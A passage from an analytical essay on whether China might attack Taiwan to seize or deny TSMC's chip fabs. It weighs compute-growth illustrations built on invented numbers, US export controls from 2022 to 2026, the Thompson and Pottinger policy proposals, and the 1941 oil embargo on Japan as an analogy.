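The plan would leave the fabs undamaged and put Washington in an awkward position, because American forces might have to fire first. It could also divide the suppliers, since governments that would cut off a TSMC taken by force might hesitate to cut off one that had changed owners on paper and still sent chips to their own companies.

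Collins and Erickson themselves call this a low-probability, high-impact contingency. Taiwan could block the sale. In 2015 it put a Chinese state-backed firm's bids for stakes in three Taiwanese chip-testing and packaging companies under a security review, and it eventually stopped them. Collins and Erickson suggest giving Taiwan's government a "golden share", a special share that could veto any takeover. American investors also own a large part of TSMC, so US authorities could try to invalidate a sale made under military pressure. The engineers might be no more willing to work for a Chinese owner than for an occupying army.

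Pressure strong enough to make Taipei give up TSMC, its most important company, might also be strong enough to win political concessions, which Beijing wants more. Demanding TSMC would make most sense if Beijing had decided that it needed chips urgently and could wait for unification, and there is little sign that it has.

The scenario still matters for the risk of war. Stopping ships by threat of force would come close to an enforced blockade, and could become one as soon as a captain refused inspection. Because Beijing would lose little at first, it might be tempted into a confrontation that it would never start by invading.

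### Chips as a bargaining counter

Beijing might also value the fabs as bargaining leverage. During a blockade, it could offer to let chips through to American companies if Washington stayed out. After taking Taiwan, it could offer to keep supplying chips in return for an end to sanctions. Collins and Erickson think that continued chip sales to American firms would probably strengthen major chip buyers that favoured accommodation and, over time, make American policymakers less willing to confront Beijing.

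In the model, an offer like this works mainly by making American intervention less likely, which lowers K and raises p. It also requires less of the fabs, which would have to keep serving their existing customers but would not have to supply a Chinese AI programme.

Such a deal would depend on trust, since Beijing could later stop supplying chips. But foreign suppliers could withhold the machines and chemicals the fabs need, so each side could punish the other for breaking the deal. That could make a settlement more stable once it was reached. The suppliers' leverage would also limit what Beijing could demand, and its offer would be worthless if the fighting had already closed the fabs.

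### How much of the motive survives

A prize that depends on several uncertain conditions loses value quickly, as a rough calculation with invented percentages shows. Suppose that working fabs were worth 100 to Beijing, as much as Taiwan's whole political value in the earlier example. If the fabs had a 50% chance of surviving, and then a 20% chance of keeping their foreign supplies and a 50% chance of keeping a willing workforce, S would be 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5. At even odds of victory, this adds only 2.5 to the score for attacking, when Beijing needed another 40. Even if all three chances were 80%, the fabs would add about 26. To tip the decision alone at those odds, they would have to be worth more than about 156 to Beijing, which would take a very strong belief in the winner-take-all assumption.

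Beijing's behaviour is also consistent with a weak motive to seize the fabs. In the Council on Foreign Relations article on the AI race, Hsiao argues that a government set on capturing TSMC would hardly be considering banning its own companies from using foreign fabs. This suggests that Beijing is not counting on captured fabs, but it does not show that Beijing is peaceful, because the ban would also suit a government preparing for a war that it expected to stop Taiwan's production.

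Xi could still overestimate China's ability to run the fabs after seizing them, but he would have to misjudge several well-known difficulties at once. His advisers might tell him, for example, that the engineers would cooperate or that foreign companies would keep doing business with the fabs for profit.

Mistaken beliefs in Washington may be the more realistic danger. Chinese state media presented American talk of destroying the fabs to keep them from China as an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", which could weaken the island's trust in its main protector. Belief in a winner-take-all race can also push officials towards riskier choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on the arrival of AGI in which participants who expected a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive American response. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The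 AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise warn that a race driven by this expectation is itself a serious security risk.

The same belief could be dangerous in Beijing even if Chinese leaders knew they could never run the fabs. They would have little reason to capture the fabs but might still see a reason to stop them from supplying the United States.

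## Taiwan's fabs as a target to deny

A war that stopped production at Taiwan's fabs would slow American AI, no matter who ended up controlling the island. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to a rival. Much less has to go right for a state to deny a rival those advantages than to secure them for itself.

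Most of the obstacles to using captured fabs, such as missile damage, power cuts, a supplier boycott and a walkout by engineers, would also keep chips from reaching American companies. In the earlier example, which used invented percentages, the fabs had a 5% chance of working after an invasion and so a 95% chance of stopping. Beijing needed another 40 points before it would attack. With a 50% chance of victory, the fabs would have to be worth 1,600 points to Beijing as a prize (1,600 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 40), but stopping them would have to be worth only about 42 (42 × 0.95 ≈ 40). The second calculation leaves out the chance of victory because even a failed invasion could close the fabs.

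China would lose Taiwan's chips too, so closing the fabs would help Beijing in the AI contest only if the United States lost more than China did.

### The case that Beijing might try it

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the American lead in AI rests largely on chips from Taiwan, and that the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of the island before 2030. They argue that China would lose less than the United States if this supply stopped, because export controls already keep most of the best chips away from it. If Chinese leaders decided that the United States was close to a breakthrough and that their own approach would not catch up, they might look for ways to slow American AI, just as Washington has tried to slow China's.

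Beijing has already shown some willingness to disrupt American supply chains by restricting exports of rare earth metals and magnets. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think this leverage may weaken with time, which could push Beijing towards more drastic action. An attack on Taiwan might then look like a way to both achieve unification and even up the AI competition. They add that this opportunity would shrink as TSMC built more capacity abroad.

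The claim about American dependence is much better supported than the one about Beijing's beliefs, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick admit. They see Beijing's motives as mainly political and consider it debatable whether Xi and other top leaders think AGI is imminent. Beijing may be betting that Americans have exaggerated the prospect, and Chinese researchers are trying routes to advanced AI other than large language models, including "brain-inspired" designs.

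A government that thinks this way has little reason to start a war over the chips going to American labs. The argument therefore describes what Beijing might do if it adopted the view of AGI that is common in Washington and Silicon Valley. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think American progress, tighter controls and heated rhetoric could lead Beijing to adopt that view.

Other writers expect a bigger effect. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, and could give China a decisive advantage, mainly because China invests about as much in its own chipmaking every year as the total funding in the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidises fabs. A Defense One (2025) report on a hearing likewise suggested that taking Taiwan might give China's leaders an enduring advantage. But the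 United States already has most of the world's AI chips, and an invasion would not take those away.

### What a halt would do to American compute

Closing Taiwan's fabs would reduce the number of new chips a country could add to its compute, but the country would keep the chips it had already installed.

The flow of new chips matters a great deal because the installed stock is growing so fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to an October 2026 entry in *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed stock eventually grows at the same rate, so a stock of 10 units would become 25 after a year. With no new chips, it would still be 10, or 40% of that level.

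Epoch AI's other figures lead to similar estimates. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry, which would put the remainder at 38%. The global stock tripled in 2025, which would put it at 33%. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, so a halt might leave only about 22% of that. Slower growth would make a halt less damaging. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, though it is not statistically significant.

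The length of the halt matters just as much. At 2.5-fold annual growth, three months without new chips would leave the United States with about 80% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and two years would leave it with 16%. After a one-year halt, American compute would stay a year behind its old path if production resumed where it had left off. If production somehow jumped straight to the level it would have reached without the halt, compute would recover to 76% of the old path within another year. Recovery would probably be slower than in either case if the fabs were damaged in a war.

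These percentages exaggerate the loss in one respect, because they assume that every new American chip comes from Taiwan. They also measure only hardware, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms, in a passage quoted in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation posted online. American developers who could get no new chips would therefore keep improving their models, but more slowly.

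### Absolute and relative loss

A country's absolute loss is how much less compute it has than it would have had without the war, and its relative loss is how much its position worsens compared with its rival's. If the United States and China both got all their chips from Taiwan, a one-year halt would leave each with 60% less compute than expected. Both absolute losses would be huge, but the ratio of American to Chinese compute would stay the same. China would gain on the United States only if it could keep making chips while the American supply stopped.

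An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on China's own output. The United States starts with 10 units of compute and China with 2, which is close to the ratio in the shares that Pham and Scholten report. After Taiwan's fabs close, the United States still gets 1 unit a year from elsewhere and China makes 1.5. China closes the gap of 8 units by only half a unit a year, so it needs 16 years to draw level. If China makes 3 units a year, it gains 2 a year and needs only 4 years. In general,

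years to parity = gap between the stocks ÷ difference in yearly output

Doubling China's output cuts the wait by three quarters because the wait depends on how far Chinese output exceeds American output, and that difference quadruples from 0.5 to 2.

Parity helps Beijing only if it comes before AGI. Suppose AGI required a fixed amount of compute, either 12 units, slightly more than the United States already has, or 20 units, twice what it has.

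| China's yearly output | Compute needed for AGI | United States gets there in | China gets there in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 12 units | 2 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.5 units | 20 units | 10 years | 12 years |
| 3 units | 12 units | 2 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 units | 20 units | 10 years | 6 years |

China reaches AGI first in only one of the four cases, where its output is high and AGI needs much more compute than the United States has. With lower output, China could still reach AGI first if it required more than 26 units, but that would take over 16 years. So attacking the fabs would let China overtake the United States only if China's output were already large or AGI were still some years away at the slower pace after the attack.

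Beijing might settle for narrowing the American lead in compute rather than overtaking it. In the illustration, that lead falls from 5 to 1 to 2.4 to 1 within two years, even with China making only 1.5 units a year. Without Taiwan, the United States would also need ten years to double its compute, compared with nine months at the recent rate of growth. Beijing might value that delay highly if it mainly feared American AGI and didn't much care about building its own first.

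But the delay would be much shorter in practice. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for AGI. The illustration also holds both countries' output constant, but each would rush to build more fabs. How quickly they could do so is a separate question.

Cutting off Taiwan's chips could also come too late. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's leading AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. By then, the rival would already have the chips it needed to start one. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher compressing a decade of development into a year. Stopping new deliveries from Taiwan would do little to stop copies that were already running, though it might limit how many more the United States could add.

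Beijing would therefore have to attack early, while the evidence for AGI was still ambiguous and its leaders had most reason to dismiss the danger. By the time they were most afraid, attacking the fabs would have the least effect. I think this weakens the argument more than any of the military difficulties do.

### Cheaper ways to slow a rival

A country that only wanted to slow American AI would have easier options than invading Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists several, including spying, using insiders or hackers to spoil training runs, and launching cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power plants that data centres depend on. Saboteurs could also tamper with the fabs themselves, and China could tighten its rare earth controls again.

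These may not be enough. Rendall and colleagues think cyberattacks might not work. A developer can restart a spoiled training run, and Beijing would have to keep disrupting several American companies at once, whereas closing Taiwan's fabs would hit them all together. Missile strikes on American data centres would do more damage but would mean attacking a nuclear power's territory. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, though they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. China could hit Taiwan's fabs, a vital part of the American AI supply chain, without striking the United States itself.

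A blockade could halt Taiwan's fabs without a direct attack on them, since they need imported fuel and materials. But a three-month halt would still leave about 80% of expected American compute. A blockade would have to last longer to have much effect, which would give Washington time and reason to break it. An analysis reported by Fox News found that a blockade could quickly spiral into a wider war with the United States and its allies.

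Beijing might gain more by threatening to shut down Taiwan's fabs than by doing so, because a shutdown would remove the bargaining leverage the fabs give it.

### Retaliation against China's fabs

Denial works only if China's fabs keep running, and the United States would have a strong reason to stop them. In the illustration, cutting China's output from 3 units a year to 1, the American level, would hold the gap at 8 units, and cutting it further would widen the gap. American forces could do this without destroying every Chinese fab. If neither country could make AI chips, the United States would keep its five-to-one advantage.

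Washington could do some of this without bombs. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, Chinese companies already struggle to mass-produce AI chips because American restrictions keep them from getting the most advanced chip-printing machines. A wartime ban on parts and servicing for the foreign machines they do have could lower their output further, though perhaps slowly.

Bombing fabs on the mainland would be much more dangerous. An American president might decide that the chips were not worth the risk of nuclear escalation, particularly if the United States had not yet joined the fighting. China could also retaliate with sabotage or cyberattacks against fabs in the United States. Beijing might therefore hope its own fabs would survive, but it would be relying on American restraint in a war that had just crippled the American AI industry.

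### Uniting the American effort

An attack might also make the United States use its existing chips more effectively. American companies compete with one another and spread their compute over many products. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top labs. A government that treated AI as a wartime priority would therefore have plenty to redirect.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* uses figures from AI 2027 to estimate how an invasion would affect American AI developers' compute. In the simulation, an invasion cuts their supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. Washington responds by giving the leading American project its rivals' compute, which multiplies that project's compute by 2.5. This equals a year's growth at the pace Epoch AI measured, so pooling would make up for roughly one year of halted production.

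In the version of the simulation where progress is proportional to compute and the invasion happens in November 2026, the leading Chinese project catches up in total computation after about 15 months, or about 23 months if the Americans pool their chips. Both figures are far shorter than the 4 and 16 years in the illustration, mostly because the simulation assumes that Chinese compute grows fivefold every year, even during a war. It also assumes that Chinese companies merge their efforts before the invasion. Both assumptions are possible, but together they make denial look much more effective than it probably would be.

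Pooling would not increase the national total of chips, Washington could do it only once, and China could do the same. But it would give the United States time to build more fabs, which would be the only lasting answer to a long halt.

### China's own losses

China still uses Taiwanese chips despite the export controls. Some are bought legally, such as the H200s that Washington allows, and others are smuggled. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A war would probably end both supplies. If a third of the 3 units a year in the illustration depended on Taiwan, China would be left with 2 a year, and parity would take 8 years instead of 4.

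The losses outside AI would be much larger. Insurance Journal (2026) published an estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce China's economic output by 11% in the first year and America's by 6.6%, including the effects of collapsing trade and lost chips. A confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, projected that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce output by 16% in China and 11% in the United States, according to Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*. On both estimates, China loses roughly one and a half times as much. An attack could therefore improve China's position in AI while weakening the economy that pays for its chips, data centres and armed forces.

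Such losses might not deter Beijing from a war for unification, as Defense Priorities, a think tank, also argues. That doesn't mean Beijing would accept the same losses to slow American AI, and a leader who cared mainly about unification would attack or hold back for political reasons. Denying the fabs to the United States matters most when the political case for war is strong but not quite sufficient, and a further advantage in AI could persuade Beijing to attack.

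In AI specifically, China might lose less than these economic figures suggest, because export controls already keep many of Taiwan's chips from it.

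## Whether export controls give Beijing a reason to attack

American export controls have left China with less to lose if Taiwan's fabs close. Critics argue that this has weakened one of Beijing's reasons not to attack. Supporters reply that controls can make war less likely by limiting China's military capabilities and keeping China dependent on foreign suppliers for longer. Critics and supporters often have different controls in mind, and the rules have changed a great deal since 2022.

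### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In 2020 the first Trump administration barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, relying on American authority over foreign goods made with American tools or software. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration went much further, restricting sales of the best AI chips to all Chinese companies and trying to stop China from making its own. *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, by the former US deputy national security adviser Matthew Pottinger, treats the limits on Chinese chipmaking as more significant than the limits on sales. American companies now needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to supply Chinese factories making processors at 16 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips).

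A year later, Washington restricted more types of chipmaking equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Washington also closed a loophole that had let Nvidia sell slightly weakened chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H20, an even weaker chip.

In November 2024, after a TSMC chip was found inside a Huawei AI processor, Washington told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for its other Chinese customers. Since January 2025, chip manufacturers have had to presume that any processor made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip, unless a trusted company confirms that it isn't, for instance because it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Phone chips can still be exempt. In 2025, the Chinese company Xiaomi released one with 19 billion transistors, which TSMC made on a 3-nanometre process.

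Trump's second administration has loosened some rules and tightened others. In April 2025 it stopped exports of the H20, and in July it allowed them again. After meeting Xi that autumn, Trump agreed to allow the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The change lets China buy more from Taiwan's fabs, but shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, and production for China may not use fab capacity that American orders need.

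Beijing then restricted the imports itself. By August it was letting in limited numbers for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the chips Washington had approved for each company had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

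The day before, the US Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that data centres anywhere in the world will need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will also need licences.

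By the start of December 2026, China's main legal supply of advanced AI chips from Taiwan had stopped, and both governments had helped restrict it.

### Less to lose

Before October 2022, AI arguably gave Beijing a reason to keep the peace. China could hope to match Western hardware by buying chips from Taiwan, and a war would probably destroy the fabs or cut off the machines and chemicals they need. The United States and its allies make most of that equipment and could build new fabs, but China could not, because it was perhaps ten years behind in most areas. Even a successful invasion would therefore leave China further behind in AI.

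The October rules undermined the first step of the argument, because Chinese designers of advanced AI chips could no longer use TSMC. The rest still partly holds, since China would find it harder than the West to replace the fabs. But by attacking, Beijing would no longer give up a route to equality in AI hardware.

In the model of Beijing's decision, this lowers L, the lost-access cost. In the earlier worked example, L fell from 20 to 5, which moved Beijing 15 points closer to attacking, out of the 40 it needed.

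Even 15 may be too much, because the controls leave the trade in ordinary chips largely alone. Roughly two-thirds of the chips made today use technology that was on the market before 2005, according to *The Endless Chip War*, a 2026 interview with the chip researcher Rakesh Kumar. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and losing them would hurt factories that have nothing to do with AI. This reason not to attack could weaken if, as Kumar expects, TSMC gives up older chips within two to three years as cheaper Chinese ones cut into its profits.

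Beijing has also lowered L by choice. It could have had many more H200s in 2026 but turned them away to reduce its dependence on American technology, so ending the American controls would not necessarily restore that dependence.

### More to gain from closing the fabs

Critics also argue that controls raise D, the value of denying Taiwan's chips to the United States. This claim differs from the one about L because it concerns what America would lose compared with China.

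In the earlier illustration, the United States had 10 units of compute and China had 2. Suppose that over the next year Taiwan's fabs would add 15 units to the American stock, which matches the recent 2.5-fold growth, and, if trade were open, 3 to China's. China also makes 1 unit itself.

| After one year | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trade, fabs running | 25 | 6 | 4.2 to 1 |
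| Controls, fabs running | 25 | 3 | 8.3 to 1 |
| Fabs closed | 10 | 3 | 3.3 to 1 |

Closing the fabs shrinks the American lead only a little under open trade, but by more than half under controls. China's position after the closure is the same in both cases. Controls make an attack look better by comparison because they make peace look worse, at least if Beijing cares a great deal about compute. This change should be counted in either D or W, the value of waiting, but not in both.

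A similar problem could arise with ordinary chips. Stratechery's *Chips and China* reports that in 2019 the United States had only 9% of the market for the oldest kinds, those above 45 nanometres, while China had 23%. It estimates that China's share had passed 35% by October 2022. If China can make its own basic chips and America can't, closing Taiwan's older fabs would also hurt the United States more than China. The export controls may have encouraged this shift, because Chinese companies that could not make the newest chips could still invest freely in older ones.

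### Worse expectations of peace

Controls might also lower W by convincing Beijing that the United States is hostile and will become more so. American officials have given it some grounds to think so. In a speech just before the October 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In the same speech he described export controls as a way to "degrade" adversaries' battlefield capabilities, a remark quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War and present-day controls.

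The political scientist Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations explains why export controls could affect the risk of war. Liberals have long argued that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it. Realists reply that dependence on a rival makes a state vulnerable, which gives it a reason to fight for control of what it needs. Copeland argues that either view can be right, because dependence restrains a state that expects trade to continue but can provoke one that expects it to end.

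The idea can be written as

value of trade = qG − (1 − q)C

where q is the chance that trade continues, G is what the state gains from it, and C is what it suffers if the other side cuts it off after it has come to depend on the trade. Let G be 10 and C be 20. With q at 0.9, trade is worth 9 − 2 = 7 to the state, which has good reason to protect it. With q at 0.5, trade is worth 5 − 10 = −5. Halving the dependence, so that G is 5 and C is 10, makes these values 3.5 and −2.5. Greater dependence therefore strengthens whichever motive the state already has.

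The United States stopped and restarted H20 sales within four months and issued a new rule three days before a friendly summit, so Beijing has little reason to put q near 1. By this theory, further sales would do little to restrain Beijing unless it expected them to last.

But low expectations lead to war only if fighting would secure what the state fears losing. A state that seizes oil wells can hope to pump the oil, as Japan hoped to in 1941, but captured fabs would probably stop producing chips. If Beijing attacked Taiwan, it would be nearly certain to lose access to advanced chips, and it would lose ordinary ones too. Copeland's theory therefore explains well why controls might remove a restraint on Beijing, but explains less well why they would make it attack. China can also reduce its dependence on an unreliable supplier, as its limits on the H200 are meant to do.

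Beijing might still see the chip controls as the start of a broader effort to keep China weak. If so, W could fall a long way, although an attack on Taiwan would invite the same sanctions that Beijing feared.

### Thompson's case for selling China chips

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and has lived in Taipei on and off for over two decades, became more worried about Taiwan when the US issued its October 2022 export controls. If China could not get advanced chips, he asked, "what use is TSMC to China?" He still doubted there would be a war, largely because the American and Chinese economies were closely connected.

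Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025) proposes rebuilding China's dependence on TSMC. Washington would let Chinese companies, including Huawei, have chips made there again and buy Nvidia's best chips. It would also close the loopholes in its ban on selling chipmaking machines to China, so that China's own fabs fell further behind. Huawei would presumably move orders from SMIC to TSMC, so China would lose more from a war.

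Thompson also argues that China has been patient because its military and industrial position improves every year. If the United States were about to develop militarily important AI while China remained cut off, China would have reason to act sooner. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* goes further, arguing that if America alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which missiles could do without an invasion.

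The plan would help China's AI companies advance, and the tougher machine ban might encourage China to develop rivals to Western equipment. Thompson admits both drawbacks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, has compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Someone who thinks Chinese AI is the greater danger will not want to strengthen it for a modest rise in L.

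The experience with the H200 also counts against the plan. Thompson expected Huawei to prefer TSMC's chips once it could buy them, and Chinese companies do seem to want foreign hardware. AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that demand for computing power was growing. Beijing held back the rest of the chips. This is only a partial test, because Washington has never reopened TSMC to Huawei or offered Nvidia's best chips. Still, if Beijing limits its companies' use of the H200, it might well refuse to depend more heavily on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

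### Pottinger's case for controlling machines

Pottinger shares Thompson's aim of keeping China dependent, but would pursue it through tighter restrictions on the means of making chips. His policy of "constrainment" is meant mainly to stop China from building a chip industry large enough to supply itself and then cut off everyone else. It would also keep chips out of Chinese weapons, supercomputers and surveillance systems.

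Chinese companies make a growing range of chipmaking equipment but buy many parts abroad. NAURA, the largest of them, had sales of $1.2 billion in 2021 and used American, European and Japanese components. The United States and its allies could restrict those parts, which Pottinger compares to controlling jet engines instead of whole aircraft. They could also restrict the older lithography machines that ASML still sells to China. The Netherlands might not need a formal ban, because it could move customers in other countries to the front of the waiting list. Pottinger would extend the restrictions to equipment for chips between 16 and 28 nanometres, which the October 2022 rules mostly did not cover.

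Pottinger argues that Xi would attack Taiwan out of optimism, believing that China could manage the economic shock. That would be harder to believe if China still relied on foreign chips and chipmaking machines. If properly enforced, the October 2022 controls on those machines would therefore be the beginning of a deterrent.

Pottinger's claim is modest. Chips are unlikely to be a main factor in a decision to invade, and Pottinger doubts that Beijing fears losing Taiwan's chips yet. Controls also tend to delay a rival without stopping it, and these would reduce allied companies' sales and perhaps slow progress across the industry.

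In Copeland's theory, dependence on foreign chips deters Beijing only if it expects to be able to keep buying them as long as it leaves Taiwan alone. A policy of keeping China from making its own chips may lead Beijing to suspect that the United States wants the power to cut it off even if China leaves Taiwan alone. Pottinger quotes Xi complaining in 2018 that other countries still controlled China's key technologies. For dependence to deter an attack, Washington would have to reassure Beijing that ordinary trade would continue while restricting China's chip industry, and sudden changes in chip policy since 2025 have made such reassurance hard to believe.

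### Chips and machines have different effects

Thompson and Pottinger disagree about how many advanced chips China should get, but both want to limit its access to the machines that make them. Restricting chips and restricting chipmaking machines have nearly opposite effects on China's dependence on foreign chips.

| Effect on Beijing | Controls on chips | Controls on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of losing Taiwan's chips (L) | Falls, because China already goes without many of them | Stays high for longer, because China struggles to make its own |
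| Value of closing Taiwan's fabs (D) | Rises, because the United States loses more than China | Falls, because China can do less to catch up during the halt |
| Value of waiting (W) | Probably falls | Probably falls |

If all that mattered were how much China would lose if Taiwan's supply of AI chips stopped and how well it could exploit the halt, the best policy for peace would be to sell China chips but withhold chipmaking machines, and the worst would be to sell it the machines but withhold the chips. Actual policy restricts both. China would therefore lose little from a halt, which gives it one less reason not to attack, but it is also badly placed to exploit one.

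The effect on W is harder to judge. Beijing might resent machine controls more, because they limit what China can make as well as what it can buy. They also work only as long as China cannot build its own machines or get around the rules. Stratechery judged American machine controls mostly a failure because of generous loopholes. If China gets enough machines to supply itself anyway, Washington will have caused resentment without keeping China dependent on foreign suppliers.

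### Controls and China's military strength

Supporters of controls also reply to critics that a weaker Chinese military would be less likely to win a war over Taiwan. This could easily matter more than the fall in L. In the worked example, Beijing had even odds of success, and the cost of war was 40 if it won and 100 if it lost. If controls cut those odds to 40%, the expected political gain would fall by 10 points and the expected cost would rise by 6. The combined loss of 16 points would slightly exceed the 15 that Beijing gained from the fall in L.

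Controls probably have not had so large an effect yet. Advanced chips help the PLA with supercomputing and AI, and Pottinger cites Phytium, a Chinese company that had TSMC make chips for military simulation before Washington blacklisted it. But even America's most advanced weapons still run on chips of 28 nanometres and older, which China can make. The missiles, ships and aircraft the PLA would use in a war in the next few years probably depend much more on these older chips than on the ones Washington restricts.

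The Cold War evidence is mixed. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Kumar thinks that being denied chip technology crippled the Soviet Union's precision weapons and made it lose the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a 1978 estimate by the Pentagon official in charge of the controls that they contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. But it considers the Soviet economy's inability to use and spread technology perhaps the more important cause of that lead. China is much better at using and spreading technology than the Soviet Union was.

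Restricted technology also tends to get past export controls. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had become quieter, and investigators discovered that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union the advanced machinery used to make the submarines' new propellers. China trades far more with America's allies than the Soviet Union did, so getting those allies to enforce controls should be harder.

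If Beijing expected export controls to hurt its forces badly in ten years but not in two, it would have some reason to fight before the damage set in.

### What Chinese officials say about the controls

Chinese officials object to the controls often and angrily, but they do not usually cite them as a reason to use force against Taiwan. Two official responses to the November 2026 rule did not mention Taiwan. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule coercion the day after it appeared and accused Washington of suppressing China's technology industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

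Two days later, Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen summit, where the two governments agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability", Xinhua reported. Ng found in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

The economist Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC comes closer to linking export controls to an attack, but it came before the October 2022 rules. In a 2020 speech that Pottinger quotes, Xi said he wanted to deter foreigners from cutting off China's supplies by making their production chains more dependent on China, which is a plan for economic rather than military retaliation.

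Chinese officials' public silence about a link between export controls and an attack on Taiwan, like Xi's silence about chips at the summits, is weak evidence about their private intentions. Hinting at a link might frighten Washington into loosening the controls. But it would also suggest that Beijing would trade its position on Taiwan for chips, and Beijing insists that Taiwan is not negotiable. Officials could therefore have reason to keep quiet whether or not they privately see a link.

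Since 2022, Beijing has restricted rare earth exports, limited purchases of American chips and paid for more production at home. A government preparing for war might do all of this, but each step also makes sense for one that wants to withstand American pressure without fighting.

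## The 1941 oil embargo on Japan as an analogy

In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and that December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Several commentators have used this history to warn that withholding chips from China could provoke an attack on Taiwan. They compare chips to oil and Taiwan to the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), the oil-rich colony that Japan set out to conquer.

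### Japan's dependence on American oil

In ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart traces the problem to the First World War. Japanese army officers thought Germany had the best army in that war and lost because its economy relied on imports that the British navy could stop. Japan was even more exposed, so the officers decided it had to become self-sufficient by conquering territory with the resources it lacked. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. The invasion used up Japan's stocks and made it more dependent on imports.

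Edward Miller estimated in *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) that Japan and its colonies produced only 15% of the oil they needed in 1938. About three-quarters came from the United States. According to Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), the United States produced 63% of the world's oil in 1940. The Dutch East Indies produced only 3%, but they were the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs.

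### The partial controls of 1940

In July 1940 Washington restricted exports of aviation gasoline rated 87 octane or higher. This protected supplies of the 100-octane fuel that American warplanes used, but Japan could still buy lower-octane fuel that its aircraft could burn. Japan then bought much more ordinary gasoline. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (An Jae-ik, 2024), a Korean study of how the embargo came about, puts these exports at 3.4 million barrels between July 1940 and January 1941, five times the 1939 average. American officials also noticed that Japan was importing aviation fuel mixed with ordinary fuel and separating the two at home.

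ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, compares the debates over which grades of gasoline Japan could buy to those over which chips Huawei may buy. Nvidia's weakened chips for China resulted from a similar rule, which allowed sales of anything below a set limit.

Washington restricted exports of scrap iron to Japan in September 1940, iron ore and steel in December, and copper in January 1941. It still allowed most oil exports because Roosevelt expected a complete cutoff would push Japan into attacking the Dutch East Indies.

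### How a freeze became an embargo

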